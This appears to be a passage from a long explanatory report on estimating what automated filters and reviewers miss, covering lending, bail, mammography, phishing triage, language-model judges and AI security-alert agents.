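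Human and automated decisions tend to break different assumptions. A loan officer may approve some applicants of every kind but rely on impressions they don't record. A filter with a fixed threshold uses only recorded data, which avoids that problem, but it approves nobody below the threshold, so weighting can't estimate the outcomes there.

Soft information matters less when several people make the decisions and cases are assigned to them at random. Suppose 20,000 loan applicants look alike on paper, and a lender randomly assigns half to each of two officers. The lenient officer approves 9,000, of whom 8,100 repay. The strict officer approves 7,000, of whom 6,600 repay. The two groups are alike apart from chance, so at least 8,100 of the strict officer's applicants would have repaid too, which means the strict officer turned away at least 1,500 good borrowers. The number could be as high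 as 2,500 if the 1,000 applicants the lenient officer refused would all have repaid.

The strict officer's recall is therefore between 73% and 81%. Without the lenient officer's records, the lender would know only that it was between 69% and 100%. Economists call this partial identification because the data limit the answer to a range, which only a further assumption or new data can narrow.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) treats the choice of officer as an instrumental variable, meaning it affects the decision but has no other link to the outcome. This requires applicants to be assigned to officers almost at random. If the lenient officer works in a richer district, more of those applicants repay anyway, and the comparison exaggerates the strict officer's misses. The method also fails if the lenient officer offers easier repayment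 terms, because then the officer affects repayment as well as approval. The officers must also differ in how many people they approve. An organisation that runs one filter with one threshold has no lenient decisions for comparison unless it tries a looser version on a random part of its traffic.

Chen and colleagues also give a formula for a single figure. With two officers, it divides the difference in repaid loans by the difference in approvals. Here that is 1,500 / 2,000, which gives a repayment rate of 75% for all applicants, or 7,500 out of 10,000. But 8,100 of the lenient officer's applicants have already repaid. The formula is accurate only if the applicants the officers disagree about are typical of everyone, and officers mostly disagree about borderline cases. Chen and colleagues call the assumptions behind exact answers overly strong, and derive bounds for situations where those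 assumptions fail.

The bail studies used a method called contraction. It starts with the defendants whom a lenient judge released, since their outcomes are on record. The algorithm picks which of them to jail until it is as strict as a stricter judge. The researchers then compare the reoffending rate among the remaining defendants with the rate among those the stricter judge released. Chen and colleagues report that the algorithms did better than some judges. But contraction can only test rules stricter than the lenient judge, so it can't reveal misses among defendants whom every judge would jail.

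Liu and colleagues show that some comparisons have a definite answer even with soft information and no random assignment. They ask whether another algorithm could be more accurate for each of two groups without widening the gap between the groups' approval rates. They fill in every missing outcome with whatever would make the existing algorithm's decision correct. If the other algorithm is still more accurate for both groups, it would be more accurate whatever the missing outcomes were.

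The method requires some good and some bad outcomes on record for every kind of case. A filter with a fixed threshold usually fails this condition, because cases below the threshold have no recorded outcomes. Liu and colleagues' draft of October 2026 doesn't yet include an application to real data.

### Letting some rejected items through

An organisation can collect the missing outcomes by approving a small random share of the items that its filter rejects. Suppose the lender approves a random 5% of the strict officer's 3,000 refusals, or 150 people, and 100 of them repay. Scaled up to all 3,000 refusals, this gives an estimate of 2,000 misses, with a 95% interval from about 1,760 to 2,210, and a recall of about 77%. The estimate needs no assumption about either officer. A sample of 150 is enough because misses are so common among the refusals. If a filter had only one miss in several thousand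 discards, the organisation would need to release far more items.

The audit costs the lender 50 failed loans. It counts the good borrowers whom the lender turned away, but it can't show that anyone could have told them from the applicants who would default, so it doesn't prove that the officer made 2,000 mistakes. If a third of refused applicants would default, lending to all of them could lose money, and the refusals may have been reasonable on the information available.

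Every rejected item needs a known chance of release. Some systems randomize their decisions, but only among items above the threshold. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* points out that items below the threshold then have no chance of release, and proposes sampling suppressed items at a fixed rate that doesn't depend on the model's scores.

In work on apple tasting, learning theorists study how many items a learner needs to release. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) traces the problem to 1992 work by Helmbold and colleagues, in which a worker at a packaging plant learns to recognise rotten apples by sight. The worker learns nothing without tasting some apples, but the plant can't sell bitten ones, so tasting them all would leave none to sell. *Apple Tasting* (2023) counts a task as learnable if the learner's regret, meaning its mistakes beyond those of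 the best fixed rule, grows more slowly than the number of items.

One way to explore less over time is to release the t-th rejected item with probability 1/√t, so the first is always released, the fourth has a 1/2 chance and the hundredth has a 1/10 chance. This releases about 200 of the first 10,000 rejected items and about 2,000 of the first million, so the share released falls from 2% to 0.2%. That may suit a learner in a stable setting. An auditor who wants to count this month's misses needs a steady rate, because borrowers and fraudsters change and the estimate gets less precise as the release rate falls.

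Li and colleagues tested a more selective kind of exploration on 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on the résumé alone, and only about one interview in ten led to a hire. One model ranked applicants by the predicted chance that an interview would lead to a hire. Another added a bonus to this score for applicants who were unlike past interviewees, because the company would learn more from interviewing them. Both models started with data from 2016 and 2017 and chose among applicants from January 2018 to April 2019, updating as results came in.

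| Who chooses the interviewees | Interviews that lead to a hire | Black or Hispanic interviewees | Women interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% | 34% |
| Model without the bonus | 32% | 4.2% | 41% |
| Model with the bonus | 27% | 24.3% | 38% |

Both models produced far more hires per interview than the recruiters did. Over these 16 months, the model with the exploration bonus produced fewer hires per interview than the one without it, but it selected many more people from groups the company had seldom interviewed.

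The study replayed old records, and the company never used either model. If a model chose 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed only five of them, the model could learn from only those five. Li and colleagues had to estimate the models' hire rates by weighting, which assumes that recruiters had no useful information beyond the records. They could test this assumption because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random. If recruiters had been spotting hidden weaknesses, strict recruiters should have chosen better candidates than lenient ones, but they didn't.

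A hire also reflects only the company's judgment of an applicant. Of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data, 296 had job performance ratings, too few to train a model on.

The bonus can't replace random release in an audit. It selects people by a fixed rule that gives an ordinary applicant with a low score no chance of an interview, so auditors can't weight the results to estimate how many good applicants the model rejects.

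### When release is unacceptable

An extra interview takes a company a few hours and may lead to a job for the applicant. A failed loan costs the lender money and can leave the borrower in debt. Catheterising a random sample of low-risk patients would expose them to an invasive procedure mainly for the hospital's benefit, which would be hard to justify unless they had agreed to take part in a trial. The case against release is strongest when the harm could be severe and would fall on outsiders. If a court released a random sample of defendants whom judges thought dangerous, the possible victims would have no say in the decision.

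An organisation can make release safer by limiting it. A lender can cap the size of the loans, and an employer can offer an interview instead of a job. The organisation can also exempt the most dangerous items from release, but then the estimate covers only the rest, and the organisation should publish how many items it exempted.

Expert judgement is one substitute for a missing outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with forecasts of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery can be observed. It evaluates models against recorded outcomes where these are certain, and otherwise against experts' guesses about what would have happened.

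In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) studied a child-abuse hotline where staff decide which calls lead to a home visit. Outcomes are available only for calls that led to one. Their model learns from the staff's decisions where these are consistent, and from recorded outcomes elsewhere. They warn that experts may agree because they share a mistaken belief, which the data can't rule out. An audit that treated every consistent rejection as correct would therefore overlook any misses caused by such a belief.

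### Waiting for the outcome

Some outcomes appear whether or not the filter kept the item. A cancer that screening misses may later cause symptoms, so an auditor can follow the people whom screening cleared and count later diagnoses. A cancer diagnosed between two screening rounds is called an interval cancer.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, used interval cancers to compare two ways of reading mammograms in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI system sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and highlighted suspicious areas. The AI therefore removed only the second reading of low-risk mammograms. The counts in the table cover two years of follow-up and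 come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Recall | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to show that the AI-supported method was no more than 20% worse, and it narrowly did. Because interval cancers are rare, a trial would need more than half a million women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 12%.

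The difference in recall was statistically significant, and screening cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Most of the gain in recall came from the 76 additional cancers that radiologists found at screening, since there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Two years of follow-up can't show how many of the additional cancers would otherwise have been found later, and how many would never have been found.

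According to ecancer, estimates suggest that radiologists could have spotted 20–30% of interval cancers on the previous mammogram. The others may have been invisible then, or may not have started growing, so an interval cancer isn't necessarily a reading error. If those percentages hold for the AI group, between 16 and 25 of its 82 interval cancers were visible, and radiologists found 93–95% of the cancers they could have seen. The count also leaves out any cancer still undiagnosed at the end of the two years. Because assignment was random, these problems should affect both groups similarly, which makes the comparison between the groups more reliable than either recall figure.

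The main drawback of follow-up is delay. The Swedish team reported in 2023 that AI had cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, but the results on interval cancers appeared only in January 2026, nearly five years after the first women joined the trial. An organisation may replace its filter several times in that time, so it has to record which version cleared each item. Using an earlier outcome, such as the 30-day cardiac events in the ECG study, shortens the wait but may measure the filter's misses less well.

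## Errors made by the people and models that check the sample

Most of the calculations so far assume that the reviewer judges every sampled item correctly, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari do in deriving their bounds. Real reviewers overlook some misses and wrongly flag some correct discards. Their sensitivity is the share of misses that they recognise, and their specificity is the share of correct discards that they confirm as correct.

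When misses are rare, even a reviewer who seldom flags harmless items can greatly inflate the estimated miss rate. Suppose a reviewer with 80% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity reads 1,000 random discards from the running example. The sample contains 0.26 misses on average, of which the reviewer reports about 0.2. The reviewer also wrongly reports 0.5% of the harmless items, or about 5. The raw estimate of the miss rate is therefore 0.52%, about twenty times the true 0.026%. Applying that rate to the whole pile gives an estimate of 495 misses instead of 25, and a recall of 49% instead of 95%.

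### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the auditor knows the reviewer's error rates, simple algebra can remove their average effect. Reported misses are either real ones that the reviewer recognised or correct discards that the reviewer got wrong:

raw rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

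true rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With the average raw rate of 0.521%, the formula gives (0.00521 − 0.005) / 0.795, or 0.026%, which is correct. But a single audit produces a whole number of reports. Five reports give an estimate of zero misses, four give −119 and eight give 358. The estimate is negative in about 40% of audits. Even if the reviewer read all 95,000 discards, chance variation in the number of false reports would give the estimate a standard deviation of about 27 misses, more than the true total.

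The auditor must also know the specificity very precisely. If it is 99.5% and the auditor enters 99.6%, the estimate rises by about 120 misses. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from zero to nearly 10%. About 80% of the variance comes from estimating the specificity in only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

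Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity plus specificity is close to 1, and cites earlier work showing that the corrected figure can have a larger typical error than the raw one. In the running example that sum is 1.795, well above 1, but the correction still fails because false reports outnumber real ones by more than twenty to one.

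### A second review of every reported miss

A better remedy is to check each reported miss again. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula for the share of positive results that are real:

sensitivity × true rate / (sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)).

Here an auditor should expect only 4% of first reports to be correct. Checking them all adds only about five readings per thousand items. If a second reviewer has the same error rates and makes independent mistakes, the expected number of false reports per thousand items drops from 5 to 0.025. In practice, some harmless items look suspicious to everybody, so the second reviewer should have more time and more evidence, such as the account's history or a conversation with the email's sender.

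If a second reviewer checks only the misses that the first reviewer reported, any miss the first reviewer overlooked stays hidden. Having someone reread the cleared items helps, but less than it would if errors in the two readings were independent. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* describes an experiment in which people searched the same displays twice. In one kind of display, they missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected if their misses had been random.

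False reports of misses make an upper bound higher than necessary, while overlooked misses make it too low. Five reported misses in a sample of 1,000 would put the bound at about 1,000 misses, but it would fall to 284 if a second review rejected all five. If reviewers recognise a share s of real misses and find none in a sample of n items, s times the elusion rate is at most about 3/n, so the elusion rate can be as high as about 3/(n × s). If s is 80%, the bound for the running example rises from 284 to 355 misses, and the guaranteed recall falls from 63% to 57%.

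The auditor usually has to estimate the reviewer's sensitivity too. Suppose someone mixes 50 known misses into the sample and the reviewer recognises 40. If the auditor allows a 2.5% chance of error for the sensitivity and 2.5% for the sample, the true sensitivity could be as low as 66%. The upper bound is then about 530 misses, and the guaranteed recall is 47%.

### Microsoft's trial of analysts who could see the verdict

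Sensitivity also depends on what the reviewer knows about the filter's decision. Bono, who works at Microsoft, ran a randomised trial of the company's phishing triage agent, which classifies emails that employees report as suspicious. The agent normally closes the emails it classifies as benign, and analysts see only the rest.

The trial used 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 of them malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono created errors. He gave ten of the malicious emails a benign verdict and a plausible explanation, and gave five harmless emails a malicious verdict. Each of 167 professional analysts then judged a queue of 25 emails. Each queue contained four malicious and 19 harmless emails with correct verdicts, plus one planted miss and one planted false alarm.

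Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups. The control group of 52 saw the emails in random order with no mention of AI. The "Aware" group of 56 saw the five emails with malicious verdicts first, along with the agent's verdict and explanation for every email. Bono told this group that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its benign ones were correct. The "Blind" group of 59 saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group, but without verdicts or explanations. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and analysts earned four times as many points for correctly identifying a malicious email as for correctly identifying a harmless one.

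The table shows the share of emails that analysts in two of the groups called malicious.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless | Benign | 14% | 35% |
| Malicious | Benign (planted error) | 54% | 83% |

Analysts who saw the benign verdict failed to catch 46% of the planted misses, compared with 17% in the control group. Each analyst had one planted miss, so these rates correspond to roughly 26 of 56 people and 9 of 52. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.001). The malicious verdicts made no statistically significant difference.

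Bono concludes that analysts gain little from seeing emails that the agent judged benign, because they mostly agree with the agent. On the original 93 emails, analysts who reviewed only the agent's malicious verdicts would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. If the agent caught only 80% of malicious emails, these analysts would find 70% of the malicious emails, compared with 79% for the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

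The results support hiding benign emails from analysts in daily work, but they don't show that people can't find the agent's misses. The control group, which didn't see the agent's verdict, found 83% of them. Reviewers who saw the verdict found 54%, so an audit of the discarded pile run that way would overlook nearly half the errors it is meant to find. If an auditor assumed 83% sensitivity for those reviewers, and they found no misses in a sample of 1,000, the auditor would calculate an upper bound of about 340 misses in the pile when the correct bound is about 525. The results therefore also support hiding the verdict from auditors.

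The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The planted misses came from only 11 malicious emails, so a few unusual ones could have changed the result substantially. Microsoft, which makes the agent, ran the study. The Aware group saw its planted miss among 19 harmless emails, after the five with malicious verdicts, so the order may have contributed to the gap. The Blind group saw the same order without the verdicts, so its results could have separated the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono doesn't report how many planted misses it caught.

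Blind review also produces more false reports. The control group called 35% of harmless emails malicious, perhaps partly because of the points system. At that rate, reviewers would file about 350 false reports per 1,000 discards, compared with 140 at the Aware group's rate, and someone would have to check them.

To blind reviewers to the filter's decisions, the auditor should hide the verdict and score, remove any explanation the filter wrote, mix in kept items and shuffle the order. The kept items are needed because a reviewer who knows that every item was discarded knows what the filter decided.

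### Why people overlook rare items

Even a blind reviewer tends to miss things that almost never appear. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task, in which misses rose from 7% to 30% as targets became rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later replications with mammograms, skin lesions and road hazards.

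Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's regular screening queue over nine months, which raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The 14 radiologists who read the queue missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

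The two settings also differed in that the radiologists in the later session knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answer, which may have made them more willing to report a cancer. A fully controlled study would need thousands of normal mammograms in the laboratory.

Prevalence mainly changes how much evidence people want before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't change reliably. The average shift in reluctance is probably overestimated, because smaller studies found bigger effects, which is a sign of publication bias. Fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

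The benign verdicts in Microsoft's trial seem to have had a similar effect, making analysts less willing to call an email malicious without making them much worse at recognising one. A standard measure of how well people tell two kinds of item apart is d′, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate after both are converted to z-scores. For emails with a benign verdict, the group averages give a d′ of about 1.2 for analysts who saw the verdict and 1.3 for the control group.

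Few laboratory studies have used prevalences below 1%, but the elusion rate in the running example is 0.026%. The effect seems to get worse at such low levels. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Reading an alert or a job application differs from searching an image, so these figures may not apply exactly.

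Researchers disagree about how many of these misses reflect a lasting judgement. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many of them to hasty responses, which people correct if they have the chance. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* and blamed drifting attention. Both explanations suggest simple precautions, such as short sessions and a button for changing the last answer.

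### Adding known positives to the queue

Most attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed. Becker and colleagues list several that failed, including delaying people's responses, filming them, and using eye tracking to show them which areas they hadn't looked at. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies. The only one that worked was a burst of trials with common targets and feedback, and it also increased false alarms.

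An auditor can do the equivalent by adding known positives to the review queue to test the reviewer rather than the filter. Adding the 50 known misses from the earlier calculation would raise the prevalence to about 5% in a queue of 1,050 items, and would also measure the reviewer's sensitivity. But most low-prevalence experiments used rates between 2% and 5%, according to Caruso and colleagues, so reviewers would probably still be too reluctant to flag positives. Adding 250 known positives instead would raise the prevalence to 20% and require 25% more reading. The auditor must leave all the added items out of the miss count.

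Feedback on every item may be harmful. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies that told people after each trial whether they were right, probably because nearly all the feedback confirmed that nothing was there. In Becker and colleagues' last experiment, extra targets appeared to help by making targets seem more common, not through the feedback.

The known positives also need to resemble the filter's misses. Items from the kept pile were easy enough for the filter to recognise, so reviewers will probably find more of them than they would of the actual misses. Confirmed past misses are better, if the organisation has enough of them.

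### Language models as reviewers

Language models can read many more discards than people can. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) puts the cost of a trusted label at about 16 times that of an AI score. At that ratio, having a model read all 95,000 discards would cost as much as about 5,900 human reviews, more than the cost of having people review the 5,000 kept items. Reading a sample or using a cheaper model would cost less.

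Some models come close to human accuracy. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a post-moderation system with accuracy within about 3.2% of human agents' on expert-labelled items. In *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), people had better combined scores for precision and recall than the models in every category, although Gemini models matched or exceeded human recall in two categories.

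But human-level accuracy may not be enough when misses are rare. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), a Claude Opus model made 3 false positives in 200 and GPT-5.5 made one. The paper treats these as negligible, reasonably, because the behaviour it measured occurred in at least 10.9% of responses. But the human reviewer at the start of this section had the same error rate as GPT-5.5, and the resulting false reports swamped the audit.

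Results on ordinary social media posts are worse. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), five combinations of model and policy had a precision between 7% and 30% on random posts. The most precise combination, which used a Llama 4 model, found 83% of violations, and its specificity works out to about 95%. If it did equally well on the running example's discarded pile, it would flag about 4,600 items, 21 of them real misses.

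A model can also give different verdicts on the same item when it is run more than once. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two older, small models did this 13–14% of the time at a temperature of 1, a setting that adds randomness to the output. At a temperature of 0, the rates were 2.8% and 7.9%. Averaging several runs reduces this variation but not consistent errors. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that AI graders of essays were too harsh or too lenient in ways specific to each model, so repeating the grading made the scores more precise but no more accurate.

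The most serious problem for an audit is that the reviewer may share the filter's errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of responses where the better one was known. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. A common formula converts the average correlation between n judges' errors, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

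n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

With a correlation of 0.56, the three models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges on a language-reasoning task. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy.

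Cheaper models are not always independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that small models built for classification tend to err on the same items as large language models. Hossain and colleagues found less overlap between the errors of the strongest models and those of small open-weight ones, with an average correlation of 0.07. Adding five small models to six strong ones gave more independent evidence and made a majority vote more accurate on both datasets. But on one of them, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 did better on their own, scoring 93.3% against 91.5%.

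A model's overall sensitivity can therefore be a poor guide to how many of the filter's misses it will find. In the earlier capture–recapture example with shared blind spots, the second filter found 80% of all relevant items but only 5 of the first filter's 25 misses, so its sensitivity as a reviewer of those misses would be 20%. A clean sample of 1,000 would then allow up to about 1,420 misses, rather than the 355 calculated from 80% sensitivity.

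### Checking the model against people

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to AI reviewers. People label a subsample that the model has also judged, and the auditor uses their labels to estimate the model's sensitivity and specificity. The formula then uses those estimates to correct the model's rate on the full set. The paper's confidence interval allows for chance variation in both the subsample and the full set. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that collecting more AI judgements can't remove the uncertainty from a small human-labelled set.

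Lee and colleagues also work out when this method is more precise than using the human labels alone. If the model has 90% sensitivity and specificity, the method is more precise only when between 17% and 83% of items are positive. In the running example, where the elusion rate is about one in 3,800, the model's error rate would have to be no higher than that, so it would have to be right about 99.97% of the time.

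The human-checked items should come from the discards being audited, because a model's error rates can change with the material. Fiedler used Mistral Large to grade biology answers from two other models. Mistral Large's sensitivity plus specificity, minus 1, was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's, where zero means no better than guessing. A random subsample of discards gives a good estimate of specificity but contains too few misses to estimate sensitivity, so the auditor needs known misses to estimate it.

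When misses are rare, it is usually better to treat the AI's verdicts as strata, checking flagged and cleared items separately, than to correct its overall flag rate for errors. Suppose a model with 80% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity reads all 95,000 discards. It flags about 495, and people review them all and find 20 real misses. A random sample of 495 discards would contain 0.13 misses on average. People then read a random 1,000 of the 94,505 items that the model cleared. If they find no misses, at most about 283 remain among the cleared items, assuming the reviewers recognize every miss they read.

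The model has found most of the misses, but the bound on the rest is hardly better than the 284 from a plain random sample. The bound remains valid even if the model shares the filter's blind spots and finds only five of the 25 misses, because the bound depends on the random sample and the people who read it.

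## Security alerts and AI agents' transcripts

In a security operations centre, detection rules search an organisation's logs for suspicious patterns, and each match raises an alert for a first-line analyst to close or escalate. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe 14 months of fieldwork at a large university's security operations centre, where two researchers worked shifts as analysts. A typical alert reports that a machine on the network contacted an outside internet address. The analyst checks whether threat databases list the outside address, searches the logs for the internal network address that contacted it, looks up which device was using that internal address at the time, and finds the device's owner. Each lookup depends on the previous answer and uses a different program, so analysts spend much of a shift copying values from one window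 to another.

The centre whose measurements Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite had 24,000 alerts on a quiet day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 2,000 hours, or a day's work for 250 people. Faulty rules don't account for most of the alerts. About 49% correctly matched activity that turned out to have a business explanation, and another 27% were attack attempts that didn't lead to a break-in. An analyst can usually tell these from a successful attack only by looking at what else happened around the same time.

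The university's AI system looks up information and drafts a report, but a person closes every ticket. When analysts consulted it on a ticket, they reused its output in the closing report more than 90% of the time, and the heaviest users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time. High reuse doesn't mean the drafts were right, since analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial tended to accept benign verdicts even when they were wrong. An agent fully becomes a filter when it closes alerts without a person.

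### How five agent designs missed attacks

Tsegai and colleagues built a test called ALERT-BENCH by replaying four days of recorded network activity through a working alert system. An agent receives one alert and can search for related alerts, events involving a particular user or address, and unusual patterns. It then escalates or dismisses the alert. The test contains 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from an attack. All five designs in the table used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

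| Design | How it decides | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then answers | 40.4% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own answer | 51% |
| ReAct | Chooses each search after seeing the last result | 52% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority answer | 54.2% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 70.2% |

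The simplest design missed the fewest attacks, and the design that processed the most text missed the most. Self-review introduced more errors than it fixed. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong, while Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and changed 132 to wrong.

Many of the misses followed searches that found nothing. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched the wrong machine or the wrong hour, but none of the designs checked whether it had looked in enough places. Some alerts may have been harder to investigate, so the empty searches may not explain the whole difference. But Direct-Prompt and ReAct made similar decisions when both had records to read. On 120 such attack alerts, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct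 escalated 79.

An organisation would have trouble noticing this habit from its results. Across the five designs, 1,148 investigations ended in dismissal without a single record, and 937 of those dismissals were correct. In a centre where one alert in 10,000 is a real attack, nearly all such dismissals would be correct.

The designs also tended to miss the same attacks. All five missed the same 26 attack alerts, compared with about nine if their misses had been independent. Escalating every alert that at least one design escalated would have caught the other 199 attack alerts, or 88%, and also sent analysts 143 harmless ones.

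### A redesign that missed 3.1%

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, in which one agent investigates and gives a verdict, citing evidence. A second agent, which can't see the first one's reasoning, looks for contradictions and gaps. A third, the judge, either decides or asks for more investigation. The judge can dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless or the search was thorough enough. AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%), escalated 18.4% of all alerts, and cost about 11 cents per alert. It made 4.8 searches on average before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one, while the earlier designs made about the same number before either decision.

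The debate between agents probably didn't cause the drop in misses. All 31 times the judge overruled the investigating agent, it correctly dismissed a harmless alert that the agent had wanted to escalate. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the investigating agent caught 50 on its own, the same number as the full system. The improvement therefore seems to come from how that agent gathers and records evidence, or from its instructions, which the researchers tuned on 170 other alerts from the same recording.

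The test is also narrower than its size suggests. Two detection rules for failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules, without any AI, would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA did. Nearly all the attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning, and AIDA missed four of the five that came from other stages of the attack.

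On a second recording, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts, though with so small a sample its true recall could be 75%. For the alert it missed, its search returned only the alert itself, and all three agents accepted the dismissal. Results also depend heavily on the underlying model. On the smaller test, the same design caught 93% of attack alerts with the open model Qwen3.5 9B and 9% with Llama 3.1 8B. An organisation that changes only the model therefore still needs a new audit.

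### Why another benchmark reports 97% detection

*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the authors' employer, detected 97.1% of 475 attacks. The table compares this agent with two designs from ALERT-BENCH. The last row applies each agent's false-alarm rate to a day with 24,000 alerts, nearly all harmless.

| | Direct-Prompt, ALERT-BENCH | AIDA, ALERT-BENCH | AWS agent, SIR-Bench |
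|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test cases that are attacks | 18% | 18% | 60% |
| Attacks missed | 40.4% | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| Harmless cases escalated | 0.1% | 1.2% | 26.6% |
| False alarms per day at 24,000 alerts | about 20 | about 280 | about 6,400 |

Part of the gap between the first and last columns comes from how readily each agent escalates. Direct-Prompt escalated one harmless alert in 1,022, so it needed very strong evidence to escalate. The AWS agent escalated more than a quarter of the harmless cases. Begimher and colleagues chose a combined score that weights detection nine times as heavily as rejecting false alarms, and they note that experienced analysts also reject only 70–80% of false alarms. Escalating a quarter of harmless cases may be acceptable when they make up 40% of the total, but a centre with tens of thousands of harmless alerts a day could not read everything the agent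 escalated.

The attacks in SIR-Bench were probably easier to confirm, too. AWS staff took 129 patterns from past incidents and replayed variations of them in cloud accounts, often with several steps, such as using stolen credentials and then copying data. Engineers reviewed each variation and rejected about 15%, some because they left too little evidence. Many alerts in ALERT-BENCH concern a single failed web request, and the agent has to discover that the request is part of a scan. The two tests share no agents or cases, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the data and how much from the agents.

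SIR-Bench also measures how much an agent finds out beyond what the alert contains. Before the test, security engineers listed the additional facts that a thorough investigation should uncover. In the attack cases, the AWS agent found 41.9% of them. It therefore often reached the right verdict on partial evidence, which could matter more when the alert itself looks harmless.

### How exclusions build a permanent discarded pile

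AI triage agents receive only activity that a detection rule has flagged. Maintainers narrow these rules by adding exclusions, and in the SigmaHQ collection they added exclusions 5.4 times as often as they removed them. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran counted these changes with a program that compares successive versions of each rule. In a sample checked by hand, 83% of the additions the program identified were genuine.

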